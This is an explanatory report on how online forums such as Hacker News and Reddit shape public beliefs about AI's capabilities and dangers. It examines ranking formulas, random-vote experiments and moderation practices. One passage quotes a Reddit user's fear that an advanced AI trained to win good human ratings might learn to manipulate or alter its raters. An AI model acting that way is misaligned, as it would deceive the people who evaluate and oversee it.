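# How online communities shape what the public believes about AI's capabilities and dangers

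## Which communities and which beliefs about AI are in question?

Online communities are websites and apps where people post claims, links and videos, and others reply to them, vote on them or share them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a regular topic on many of them since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Engineers and company founders take part, as do many people with no technical training, who come away with some idea of what AI can do and whether to worry about it. A lay belief about AI is one held by someone without professional knowledge of it. These beliefs matter politically because most voters and legislators have never built an AI system, and governments are now deciding how to regulate AI. How much online discussion shapes these beliefs depends a good deal on the community and the belief.

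### The platforms

Hacker News is a link-sharing site for programmers and people who start technology companies. Y Combinator, a startup investment firm, owns and funds it, but the Hacker News FAQ says the staff who run it are editorially independent. Users submit links and vote for the ones they find interesting. The front page ranks stories mainly by votes and age, though user flags, moderators and software that demotes overheated threads also affect the order. An author's reputation does not raise a new post's rank. Experienced users can downvote comments, but nobody can downvote stories, so a story's points measure approval but not dislike.

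The Hacker News guidelines treat most of what television news covers as off topic and welcome "anything that good hackers would find interesting". AI fits that description. In *How much of HN is AI?*, the blogger lcamtuf checked the site's top five stories for each day of February 2026 and found only three days without a story about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. On two other days, four of the five stories were about AI.

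Reddit is bigger and far more mixed. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 5,511 American adults in the first half of 2026 and found that 25% use it. Users skew young (40% of adults under 30 use it, compared with 6% of those 65 and over), and college graduates are three times as likely to use it as people who stopped at high school. The site is divided into subreddits, which are topic communities with their own moderators and rules and names that begin with "r/". Users vote posts and comments up or down, and the score displayed is roughly the upvotes minus the downvotes. The order of posts and comments within a subreddit depends heavily on these votes, while software selects what appears on a user's home page.

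Subreddits attract different users, so a claim about what "Reddit" thinks of AI means little unless it specifies the subreddit. For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two subreddits about harm from AI: r/AIDangers, which mostly discusses threats to society or to human survival, and r/ChatbotAddiction, where people describe being unable to stop using chatbots. The two subreddits had just over 26,500 members combined. Reddit users write under pseudonyms, and the researchers had no data on their age, sex or education. Pew's figures describe Reddit's users as a whole, so they can't be used to determine who writes in r/AIDangers.

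X, formerly Twitter, has fewer American users than Reddit (18% of adults, by Pew Research Center's count), but many AI researchers and executives argue there in public under their own names. Famous people start with an audience of followers, an advantage they don't have on Hacker News. Posts can also reach strangers through the "For You" feed, which mixes them with posts from accounts the user follows. An AI model ranks all of these posts by how likely the user is to respond, according to code that X (2026) updated in May 2026. In Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann pointed out that older versions of the code openly contained a preference for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner. In the newer design a trained model selects the posts, and its preferences are not written out in the code.

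YouTube and TikTok come closest to a general audience. Pew Research Center found that 84% of American adults use YouTube, including 65% of those 65 and over. TikTok reaches 37%, and people without a college degree use it more than graduates do, the opposite of the pattern on Reddit. Recommendation software chooses most of the videos people see. Likes and replies help determine which comments appear first, but neither company has explained its ranking rules in full. Commenters are reacting to a video they have just watched, so its maker has already chosen the subject and usually the tone.

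LessWrong is much smaller. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, founded it as a forum for careful reasoning. Of the 558 people who answered the forum's own survey in 2023, more than half worked in computing, and the median age was 29. Members vote on posts and comments, and the votes of members with a strong record count for more. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution. This report includes the forum, which is not a representative sample of the public, because its members spent years developing arguments about existential risk before those arguments reached a wide audience. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

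### Capability beliefs and danger beliefs

Capability beliefs are about what AI systems can do now or will soon be able to do. Danger beliefs are about how much harm AI does or could do, from lost jobs to human extinction. People hold every combination of the two, although they often argue as if the two went together.

The belief that AI is dangerous can depend on the belief that it is capable. One Reddit user in Zhu and colleagues' collection feared that an advanced system, built to earn good ratings from humans, might learn to manipulate or even alter the humans who give them. That fear makes sense only if the system is very capable.

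Company announcements are the obvious place to look for the belief that AI is both capable and safe. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, calls it the smartest and best-aligned model in the world and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. "Aligned" means, roughly, that a system does what people intend. OpenAI has a product to sell, and "best-aligned" compares the model with other models without promising that it is harmless. A reader who takes the page at face value will still believe that the model is both powerful and under control.

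People most often overlook the position that AI is weak but harmful. One person in Zhu and colleagues' collection described depending on a chatbot for about a year during a lonely period, which culminated in the chatbot producing something so upsetting that the user was left with guilt and shame. A program only needs to keep a lonely person talking to cause this kind of harm, so someone can take the harm very seriously while believing that the technology isn't very capable.

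The remaining combination is the belief that AI is weak and harmless. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) divides people into power users, resisters and doubters, and the doubters "still see AI as glitchy chatbots and viral fails". Axios doesn't describe what doubters fear, so "harmless" is an inference, but a person who knows AI mainly for its funny mistakes has little reason to worry about it.

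Beliefs about AI's capabilities and beliefs about its dangers are connected. Arguments about extinction assume very capable systems, so someone who thinks AI is weak will usually dismiss them. Everyday errors, however, are a greater danger when systems are less capable, so a clinic that relies on a poor diagnostic program is worse off than one that relies on a good one. News of a stronger model can therefore frighten one reader and reassure another, and a pollster who asks only about "concern" might see no change.

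The word "skeptic" has several meanings in debates about AI, so a headline about rising AI skepticism can't be interpreted without the survey question. A capability skeptic thinks AI can do much less than is claimed. A risk skeptic doubts that AI poses a severe or catastrophic danger, however capable they think it is. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) calls Americans "deeply skeptical of AI" because more adults expect AI to harm society than to help it and most think it is advancing too quickly. Those people are close to the opposite of risk skeptics. It would also be odd to call them capability skeptics, since few people object to the speed of a technology that they think is making little progress. Elsewhere, the same publication uses "skeptical" to describe Democrats' doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI.

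Two dimensions are a simplification. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals and analyzed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts. They found that people disagree about whether AI comes about by design or by scale, whether a system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down development. The last is a policy preference, and two people with identical beliefs about capability and danger can differ on it. Anthis and colleagues also cite earlier work that separates stories about existential risk from stories about immediate harms to society. Both count as danger beliefs here, though the first assumes a much more capable machine. Their interviewees were all professionals, so these three distinctions may fit laypeople less well.

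### Why people depend on what others report

Anyone can test some beliefs about AI's capabilities by using a chatbot. But in Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 51% of American adults used no chatbot, and 24% used one daily. Those who do use one mostly use the free version. According to The Decoder, only 5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay for a subscription.

The free version of ChatGPT can be a poor guide to the best one. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026, paying Plus and Pro users got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while free users got GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in that family. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described free users as restricted to the weakest model. OpenAI objected that Luna was better than the free model it replaced. The Decoder's writer conceded this but maintained that free users no longer had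 any access to the company's frontier reasoning models, and that many of them assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". Both sides are right, but the lack of access matters more for lay beliefs. The pattern continued in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra went to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu accounts on its first day, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers Astra for "your hardest projects".

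Voice modes give a particularly misleading impression of what AI can do. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) observed that people naturally assume the AI they can talk to is the smartest one, but ChatGPT's voice mode was running on a much older and weaker model. He was prompted by Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, who had contrasted the voice mode that fumbles simple questions in Instagram videos with OpenAI's top paid coding model, which could spend an hour restructuring a large body of software. Karpathy explained that developers can train a model hard on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program passes its tests, and that business customers pay well for those tasks. Progress has been fastest on work that people who don't program never look at, so even a subscriber who asks only for recipes and holiday plans will miss most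 of it.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans is less flattering. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in February, he argues that if people use a chatbot only a couple of times a week and can't think what to do with it on an average day, it hasn't changed their lives. He adds that OpenAI's talk of a "capability gap" sounds like a way to avoid admitting that the product lacks a clear purpose. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can rebuild a code base even if most people have no everyday use for it. But readers who take Evans's point as proof that the models are weak are mistaking evidence about usefulness for evidence about capability.

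Beliefs about AI's dangers are even harder to check firsthand. Using a chatbot may teach someone that it makes mistakes or is hard to stop using, but it won't show them whether a future system would escape human control or how many jobs will disappear. Nearly everyone, including most engineers, relies on what other people say about such questions. Online communities are one source, along with newspapers, television, colleagues and family.

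### From a post to a policy

Online discussion can affect how a country governs AI only through a series of steps, and showing that each step happened requires its own kind of evidence.

| Step | What has to happen | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | Someone puts a claim about AI online | Archives of posts and comments |
| Selection | Votes, software or moderators raise some claims and sink others | Logs of votes, positions and removals; experiments that alter them |
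| Reading | People outside the field see the claims that rose | Viewing logs, browsing records, surveys of media habits |
| Belief change | Readers believe something they would not otherwise have believed | Randomized experiments; more weakly, repeated surveys of the same people |
| Policy | Officials act differently because opinion moved | Polls set against votes and drafts, consultation records, interviews with officials |

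Logs are good evidence for the early steps in a claim's spread, but it is easy to read too much into them. On one day the most upvoted story on Hacker News was a post from X whose author believed that "entire companies" were "under AI psychosis", borrowing a popular phrase for delusions that grow out of long conversations with chatbots. In 14 hours it collected 1,404 points and 697 comments, while the runner-up had 960 points. Someone had made a claim on X, and voters on Hacker News made it prominent there. The numbers don't measure how many people without technical training saw the claim or how many voters changed their minds. Many of those voters presumably agreed already, and others may have wanted to watch the argument.

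Surveys can measure what the public believes at a given moment, and how that differs between people who use a site and people who don't. They are much weaker evidence about causes. For example, a survey would find that members of r/AIDangers fear AI more than other people do even if reading the forum had no effect on anyone, because people who already fear AI have every reason to join. Comparing when forums and polls change doesn't solve this problem, because a dramatic product launch can affect both in the same week.

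Random assignment deals with both problems. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly switched some X users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others the other way. Later differences between people who switched and people who didn't therefore have to come from the feed. But they studied politics rather than AI, and because they changed the whole feed, they can't isolate the effect of any single claim. Experiments that show volunteers one post and then question them can isolate its effect, but a few minutes in a study are a poor substitute for months of scrolling.

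The step from opinion to policy is the hardest to test, because researchers can't randomly assign which legislatures have worried voters. They have to work from records and interviews, and account for ways online communities could influence officials without changing what most people believe. For example, a legislator's aide may read Hacker News, or a small group may organize online and show up in person. Axios reported in April 2026 that protests were becoming more common in San Francisco and in places where companies plan data centers.

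## How do votes and ranking decide which claims are seen?

A busy forum receives far more posts than anyone can read, and most visitors look only at the top of the list. The rule that orders the list therefore largely determines which posts they see. Hacker News and Reddit have both published code for their ranking rules at some point, so outsiders could work out how much a vote affected a post's position.

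### How Hacker News orders stories

The most detailed outside account is Ken Shirriff's *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013). Shirriff downloaded the top 60 stories every minute for several days, calculated where each one should stand according to the published code, and looked for stories that were out of place. Most of them stood where this formula put them:

rank value = (points − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalty factor

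The site sorts stories by rank value, highest first. Subtracting 1 from the points starts a new story at zero. Raising the result to the power 0.8 makes each extra vote worth slightly less than the one before. The 2 in the second bracket makes a new story count as two hours old. Shirriff (2009) explained in *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* that this limits the advantage of being very recent.

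Age has the larger exponent, so it eventually outweighs votes. Even a story that gains votes at a steady rate will sink, because its points grow in proportion to its age while the age penalty grows faster. The effect is strong within a day. By this formula, a one-hour-old story with 12 points ranks level with a six-hour-old story with 100.

The penalty factor is 1 for an ordinary story and less than 1 for a story that the site holds back. A story with 100 points and a penalty factor of 0.4 ranks like an unpenalized story of the same age with about 32 points, although the page still displays 100. To find the equivalent score, p, the two ages cancel out, leaving (p − 1)^0.8 = 0.4 × 99^0.8. Raising both sides to the power 1.25 (that is, 1 ÷ 0.8) gives p − 1 = 99 × 0.4^1.25, or about 31.5.

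Shirriff calculated that about 20% of front-page stories and 38% of second-page stories carried such a penalty. His own article on the subject would have ranked fifth, but a penalty factor of 0.2 removed it from the front page within minutes. He later heard that software for detecting organized voting had been triggered by mistake.

One penalty applied to stories with at least 40 comments and more comments than points. It multiplied a story's rank value by the square of its ratio of points to comments, though Shirriff suspected the cube. With the square, a story with 100 points and 200 comments would keep a quarter of its rank value. One story fell from 5th place to 22nd when it reached 40 comments. This penalty would have quickly buried a claim about AI that provoked a long quarrel and few upvotes. The post about companies "under AI psychosis" would have escaped it, since it had twice as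 many points as comments.

These numbers are from 2013, and the site has surely changed since. The version before the one Shirriff analyzed in 2009 had an exponent of 1.4 on age and no penalties, and the operators could change the constants while the server was running. The Hacker News FAQ still describes dividing the points of stories and comments by a power of time, but it gives no exponents. The 32 points illustrate how a penalty works, and nobody outside the company can say what today's figure would be.

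### How Reddit ordered posts and comments

Reddit's traditional order for posts is called "hot". The code that Reddit published, with a copyright notice running to 2014, calculates it like this:

rank value = sign × log10(net votes, ignoring any minus sign) + (submission time − 1,134,028,003) ÷ 45,000

Net votes are the post's score. The sign is +1 for a positive score, −1 for a negative score and 0 for a tie. The code replaces a score of zero with 1 because zero has no logarithm. The long number is a moment in December 2005, around when Reddit began, written as a count of seconds since 1970, which is how computers record time.

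The logarithm makes early votes count much more than later ones. Ten net votes are worth 1, a hundred are worth 2 and a thousand are worth 3, so the first ten votes lift a post as much as the next ninety. The 45,000 seconds are 12.5 hours, so a post needs ten times as many net votes to stay level with one submitted 12.5 hours later.

The formula doesn't use the current time. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, showed that it doesn't have to, because old posts keep their rank value and newer posts enter with higher ones. Lobsters, a smaller technology forum, uses the same method. Raykar (2026) explained that its code fixes the age term when someone submits a story and compresses the votes with a logarithm.

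Miller also pointed out a weakness in how "hot" handles disputed subjects. It uses only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so it treats a post with 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes the same as one with 100 upvotes and no downvotes. Both display a score of 100, so readers can't tell from the score whether a claim about AI divided the forum almost evenly or was liked by a smaller group with no objections.

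Reddit ranks comments differently. Its default order, "best", estimates what share of voters would approve of a comment and uses the low end of the plausible range, so that a comment with very few votes doesn't jump to the top. Under the formula in amix (2016), *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)*, a comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes gets 0.86, while one with 100 upvotes and 25 downvotes gets 0.75 and ranks below it. "Hot" would reverse their order. A comment that most voters like but a fifth reject can therefore rank below a bland one.

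Under the same formula, a single downvote can sharply lower a new comment's score. A comment with one upvote and no downvotes scores 0.38, and one downvote cuts that to 0.16. The formula doesn't account for a comment's age, which the developers of Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, regard as its main flaw. They argue that the earliest comments collect the upvotes and later ones stay at the bottom, where nobody finds them. If they are right, a correction that takes three hours to write starts at a serious disadvantage to a quick joke.

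### What one random vote can do

The formulas show how votes move a post but not why people vote as they do. Some voters may be herding, which means following earlier votes instead of judging independently. Reddit users surveyed by Priestley and Mesoudi said other people's votes had little effect on their own, but people may be poor judges of this. Ordinary voting records can't settle the question either, since a comment with a high score may just be a good comment. To test for herding, researchers have to add votes at random and see how people vote afterward.

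For *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a social news site where people rate comments up or down. They gave some new comments one upvote, gave others one downvote and left the rest alone. The upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. In *The Problem With Online Ratings*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Aral added that the upvoted comments were 30% more likely to reach a rating of 10. The site's mean was 1.9.

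Downvotes had no lasting effect in that experiment because two reactions cancelled out, Taylor (2013) explained in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. Some users added their own downvotes, while others upvoted the comment to correct what they saw as an unfair rating. The researchers also found little sign that the fake votes had merely attracted a different kind of voter, and concluded that some people had changed their opinion, meaning how they rated a comment. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind about the subject under discussion.

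Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested the idea on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It voted either immediately or after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the post's final score, and the researchers removed their own vote from the total. The experiment covered 93,019 posts, and a second program did the same with 96,486 comments, each the newest on a post then rising on Reddit's front page.

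| Experiment | Default order on the site | One random upvote | One random downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | By time | Final rating up 25% | No lasting change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | Votes and age | Final score up 11.02% | Final score down 5.15% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | Share of upvotes, among replies to the same comment | No clear effect | Final score down 37.4% |

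The results for comments are almost opposite. On the first site an upvote helped a comment and a downvote did no lasting harm, whereas on Reddit an upvote did little and a downvote was very damaging. The most important design difference is probably how comments were ordered. The first site, which Muchnik and colleagues studied, sorted comments by time, so their votes couldn't move a comment up or down the page and could only affect people through the rating they saw. On Reddit a vote changes both a comment's rating and its position.

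This may explain why downvotes did more harm on Reddit. Readers can correct an unfair downvote only if they see the comment, and Reddit by default showed only the top 200 comments on a post. Glenski and Weninger thought a single downvote might push a comment in a long thread out of view, but they couldn't test this because they hadn't recorded each comment's position on the page. Other differences may also have contributed. Muchnik and colleagues found that friendship and topic both affected herding, and the first site let users mark each other as friends, while Reddit users mostly reply to strangers.

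For posts, Glenski and Weninger were confident that most of the gain came from visibility. An upvoted post rises, more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. They call this "herding", but a voter who likes a post they saw only because it ranked well has still judged it independently. The experiment by Muchnik and colleagues is therefore better evidence that people copy one another, while the Reddit experiment better shows what an early vote does on a site that ranks by votes.

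The averages can mislead because scores on Reddit are so unequal. More than half of the posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never received a vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier paper on the same posts, reported that an upvote did not change the median score. The 11% comes from the few posts at the top of the distribution, where an upvoted post was 24.6% more likely than an untouched one to reach 2,000 points.

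Statistical tests can also disagree on data like these. Once the researchers removed the top 1%, the average score of upvoted comments wasn't significantly higher than that of untouched ones, but two tests that compare whole distributions did find a difference. The upvotes therefore had no clear effect, though the results don't rule one out. The finding about downvoted comments is better supported, since their average score fell and their chance of reaching a very high score fell by 46.6%.

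Timing mattered less than one might expect from the formulas. An upvote helped a post about as much after an hour as immediately. For comments, however, the effects faded with delay, and an upvote an hour late had no significant effect.

A change to Reddit's "hot" formula may complicate the experiment. Reddit made the change on January 12, 2014, while the experiment was running, according to mbillard's *An introduction to ranking algorithms seen on social news aggregators*. Business Insider's *Two Programmers Claim Reddit's Voting Algorithm Is Flawed* reported a complaint that the older public code ranked new posts with negative scores below posts from the previous year, though a commenter on Hacker News disputed this. If the programmers were right, one or two early downvotes could make a post disappear from view permanently.

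Popularity that starts by accident can last. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment in which Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking of songs in an online music market, and over time the songs falsely ranked as popular became popular. A high score on a claim about AI is therefore weak evidence that the claim was better than others posted the same day, since it may have had better luck in its first hour.

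A high-ranking post may also have benefited from "vote nudging", Glenski and Weninger's term for asking a few friends to upvote a post while it is new, so that it gets through the period when most posts stop getting attention. They tested only one vote at a time, but they expect several to have a larger effect. To reduce herding, Reddit gave moderators the option in 2013 of hiding the scores of new comments for a set period, as MIT Sloan Management Review noted. Hiding scores prevents people from copying them, but early votes can still decide which comments are on top.

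It is unclear how far these findings apply to arguments about AI, because neither experiment examined AI as a topic. The Reddit votes date from almost nine years before ChatGPT, and herding varied by topic on the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, so discussions of AI could show more or less of it. Both experiments measured scores rather than beliefs, so it would take other experiments to find out whether a visible score makes a reader more likely to believe a claim.

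### Sorting the same comments differently

A site can change the tone of a discussion just by reordering its comments. In *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, Böwing and Gildersleve (2024) collected 1.2 million comments on 5,874 articles in the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, which hosts one of the largest German-language forums. They sorted each discussion by 66 rules, which combined 11 basic orders (such as newest first, most upvotes first or random) with two ways of treating comments that editors had picked and three ways of displaying replies.

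The researchers examined what a reader would see under each rule, both in the first ten comments and over the whole discussion. Software scored each comment on how positive or negative it was, how closely it kept to the article, how varied its vocabulary was and how readable it was. For each quality, the researchers compared the rule's order with the best and worst possible orders. For positivity, for example, a result of 1 means that the rule put the most positive comments first, −1 means that it put them last, and 0 means that it did no better than a random order.

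Böwing and Gildersleve found large differences between rules on all four measures, partly because the groups whose judgments feed the rules prefer different comments. The newspaper's editors tended to pick comments that were positive, prompt and complex, while readers preferred comments that stayed close to the article and came from prominent members of the forum. Böwing and Gildersleve also cite evidence of this gap outside Austria, from research on the *New York Times* in which only 17.2% of comments made both the readers' and the editors' lists.

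The default sort order matters most, since earlier research found that most users never change it. On some platforms, people view only about 3% of the comments. Two people could therefore read the comments on an article about AI and jobs and come away with different impressions of the mood, because one site showed the newest replies first and the other showed the most popular.

But Böwing and Gildersleve only simulated the rearranged comments and didn't show them to readers. They also measured each comment's tone rather than its position, and an angry comment can attack either AI or the people who fear it. Their work shows that sorting changes the character of the top comments in a discussion. Sorting probably also changes which side appears to be winning, but they didn't test that.

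### Newer evidence from Reddit's front page

The nearest thing to a recent follow-up of the Reddit experiments is a study of r/popular, a list of trending posts that was the default for new users for years. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026) saved the list's top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and analyzed a random sample of 10,000 posts. They matched posts that were alike in age, rank, title and previous activity, then compared those that later moved up with those that didn't, without adding any votes of their own.

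Posts that climbed at least one place received about 8% more comments over the next two minutes, and posts that climbed at least five places received about 10% more. Comments also helped posts rise. A post that had received more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up. Recent votes were more strongly associated with rising than comments were, but the researchers did not test votes with the matching method. Matching provides weaker evidence than random assignment because the posts may have differed in unrecorded ways. Still, the pattern fits the loop that Glenski and Weninger had proposed, in which attention raises a post and a higher place brings more attention.

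Replies helped a post climb on r/popular, whereas Shirriff found that a long argument could sink a story on Hacker News. Chan and colleagues found that a larger proportion of toxic or removed comments had no significant effect on whether a Reddit post moved up or down. They didn't separate comments that agreed with a post from comments that disagreed. If Reddit's software doesn't separate them either, people who reply to an exaggerated claim about AI to refute it are helping to keep it in view.

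### How many visitors vote

All of these systems depend on people voting, and few seem to do so. Glenski and colleagues estimated that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. At that rate, 250 people would decide the order of posts for a crowd of 100,000. The figure is a rough guess, and the researchers acknowledged that their data didn't show it directly. In the later paper, Glenski and Weninger wrote only of "a very small number". They also cited a rule of thumb that about 10% of users do the voting and posting, a share forty times as large. Both estimates make voters a small minority, but the exact number is too uncertain to rely on.

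Active participants often aren't typical of everyone else, so a small group of voters may not represent the wider community. Women make up 45% of *Der Standard*'s online readers but only 20% of the people who actively comment, according to research that Böwing and Gildersleve cite. Comparable figures for people who vote on AI posts would be more useful, but Reddit doesn't publish them.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has made a similar criticism. In Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, he wrote that r/popular was supposed to show what was most popular but really showed what was "liked by the most active users on Reddit", and that it gave a false impression of a single Reddit culture. Huffman had a reason to disparage the list, because Reddit wanted to promote personalized feeds, but his description fits what researchers had found. In December 2025, The Express Tribune's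 *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* reported the decision.

The replacement followed in October 2026. Reddit's home page now has a "For You" feed, which mixes posts from subreddits a user has joined with recommendations based on the user's interests and activity, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed* (2026). A separate "Following" tab shows posts from joined subreddits (Bell, *Reddit is adding a 'for you' feed for recommendations*, 2026). Someone who has never joined a subreddit about AI may now see its posts because they are interested in programming or job losses.

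Personalized feeds may reduce the power of a few hundred early voters, but Reddit hasn't published enough for outsiders to know. Personalization also makes it harder to study how posts are selected. Chan and colleagues could audit r/popular because everyone who opened it saw the same list in the same order. When each user sees a different list, researchers have to create simulated accounts or persuade real people to share their feeds. Outsiders can still look up the highest-scoring AI posts in a subreddit, but that list no longer shows what a typical Reddit user saw.

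## What do moderators and forum rules change?

Votes affect what a forum's readers see, but moderation can override them. Moderation means removing, demoting or restricting posts and users. Staff, volunteers, ordinary users who flag posts, and software all take part. On Hacker News one team of moderators applies the same rules to the whole site, while on Reddit volunteers write separate rules for each subreddit.

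### How a story falls on Hacker News

Hacker News users with about 30 points of karma can flag stories they think don't belong on the site. Karma is roughly the upvotes minus the downvotes on everything a user has posted. The site's lead moderator, who posts as dang, has explained that flags lower a story's rank and that the software "kills" a story with enough of them. A dead story accepts no new comments, and only users who have turned on a special setting can see it. Users can also vouch for a dead post to restore it. However, in *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*, DeVault (2017) tracked the site for five months and found that flagged stories almost never come back this way.

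Software can lower a story's rank without any flags. Besides the penalty for heated threads, Hacker News' *FAQ* lists "account or site weighting" as a factor in ranking, but gives no values for it. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (Shirriff, 2013) estimated that many websites, including those of *The Guardian*, YouTube and Reddit, carried a penalty factor of between 0.25 and 0.8. At 0.25, a story with 100 points would rank like an unpenalized one with fewer than 20. One user theorized that the weights offset the extra votes popular news gets when several people submit the same story. If similar weights still apply, a *Guardian* article about AI needs more votes to reach a given rank than the same article would on a little-known blog.

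Moderators can also act directly. They told DeVault that they often "downweight" unsubstantive or sensational stories, but rarely bury a story unless it is a duplicate or kill one unless it is spam. They can also help a story by inviting its author to resubmit it with some upvotes already added and protection from flags, as they did for DeVault's own article criticizing them.

Three of these mechanisms affected one post in January 2019. The programmer James Fisher had written about his parents' belief in a flat Earth, and the post had been at the top of the site for about an hour when it dropped to 26th place. Fisher writes in *How Hacker News stays interesting* that he emailed the moderators and quickly learned that a moderator had penalized the post, the software for overheated discussions had then reacted, and users had flagged it. The moderator was less concerned about the article than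 about the discussion, which had turned into religious quarrels and harsh judgments of Fisher's family. The post had 173 points and 211 comments.

Fisher came to agree with the decision. He considered it closer to curation than censorship, because he had received a polite explanation and because anyone could see a new post listed among much older ones. But he got the explanation only because he asked, and few readers compare the ages and scores of stories to work out which have a penalty.

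Moderators can reverse some of these decisions. The FAQ says they sometimes turn off unfair flags, and Sam Altman (2014), in *An Update on Hacker News*, wrote that they review flagged posts and take flagging rights away from users who misuse them. Altman, who now runs OpenAI, was then president of Y Combinator. DeVault also wanted a public log of moderators' actions, because people who upvoted or commented on a story have an interest in knowing why it disappeared, and suggested a menu of common reasons to save moderators work. The moderators replied that there were far too many actions to explain, but that they answer nearly everyone who emails. In July 2026 dang expected to add something similar to DeVault's menu for users, who would have to give a reason when they flag a post. This would not explain the penalties that moderators apply themselves.

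Shirriff estimated that about 20% of front-page stories carried a penalty. That figure combines the effects of site weights, users' flags, software that penalizes heated threads, and moderators' decisions, so it doesn't show how often moderators stepped in. Many penalties appeared around 9 a.m., possibly when moderators started work, but he couldn't separate their actions from users' flags. The figure also leaves out stories that a penalty had already pushed off the front page.

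### Why a neutral rule can fall hardest on divisive subjects

As far as outsiders know, the penalty for stories with more comments than points doesn't depend on what anyone wrote. Suppose two stories about AI each get 200 comments. One describes a clever new program and gets 350 points. The other predicts that AI will eliminate most office jobs and gets 120, because many commenters think it is wrong. The software would demote only the second story.

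In 2014, the user edwintorok submitted a blogger's claim that Hacker News penalized stories about social issues. In the resulting thread, *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)*, a moderator replied that the code did not take a story's subject into account, except for temporary penalties that kept copycat stories about a major news event from filling the front page. Users flagged angry, predictable arguments on any subject that divided them, including basic income and the design of programming languages. Critics answered that users are part of the system, so if their flags sink certain subjects, the system is biased against those subjects regardless of the code. Both descriptions are accurate, but the critics' description matters more to someone who learns about AI from the front page, because that person sees only the result.

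The moderator's main argument for demoting such threads was that constant fighting drives thoughtful users away and leaves the site to people who enjoy fighting. One critic predicted that thoughtful users would leave if nothing controversial stayed visible. Neither offered data. Another proposal was to close the comments on sensitive stories but leave the stories up. A user objected that bad stories would then go unanswered, because a rebuttal on another blog would appear hours or days after the original had collected its votes. Demoting a thread that contains a false claim about AI involves the same trade-off, since fewer people see the claim but fewer also see the corrections underneath it.

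Nobody appears to have measured whether Hacker News demotes stories about AI more often than other stories with the same points and age. The blogger's similar test for social issues shows how easily such a measurement can go wrong. Some keywords matched only two or five stories, and two of the five penalized stories with "female" in the title were about animals. Outsiders also lack data on flagged and dead posts, which dang said the site had removed from its public data feed because other websites were displaying them as ordinary posts (quoted in Willison, 2024). A researcher could still record the rankings from the site itself, as DeVault did.

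AI stories regularly reach the front page of Hacker News. In 2026 the site's users discussed a count in which 50% to 60% of the daily line-up was about AI or written by it, up from 40% in February. Some thought the categories were too broad, but others said the result matched what they saw. The site's rule based on points and comments could still affect which AI stories stay visible. lcamtuf noted that the AI stories were often vendor announcements, which may provoke less argument than predictions of mass unemployment. But the rule works against claims that split the site, whether or not they criticize AI.

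The rules on tone are less even-handed. Hacker News' *Guidelines* tell commenters not to post "shallow dismissals, especially of other people's work", but have no equivalent rule against shallow praise, so a one-line comment may call a new AI product amazing but not worthless. Y Combinator's *New Hacker News Guideline* defended an earlier rule against "gratuitous negativity" by arguing that new ideas are fragile and that the site should help startups. The guidelines do discourage hype elsewhere by forbidding sensational titles and using the site mainly for promotion. The rules as written don't bar reasoned skepticism about AI's capabilities, but nobody seems to have studied how moderators apply them to skeptics and enthusiasts.

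Users could also flag stories to suppress views they dislike. DeVault thought this was common because flags are the closest thing to a downvote on stories. In January 2026, dang checked the accounts that had flagged one political story. About half a dozen were abusing the feature, but the others had flagged many kinds of stories. Dang concluded that most of those others weren't acting for purely political reasons. Hacker News usually takes flagging rights away from abusive accounts. The site did this check itself and covered only one story, but dang published examples of the other stories those accounts had flagged.

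### What subreddits forbid

Reddit leaves most moderation decisions to volunteers. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025) describes a queue where volunteers approve or remove content that users have reported or software has caught. Moderators can also lock a thread to stop new replies, or ban a user. Many spend more than 20 hours a week on this work, but they still miss a lot of rule-breaking, so a subreddit's posted rules are an imperfect guide to what people see there.

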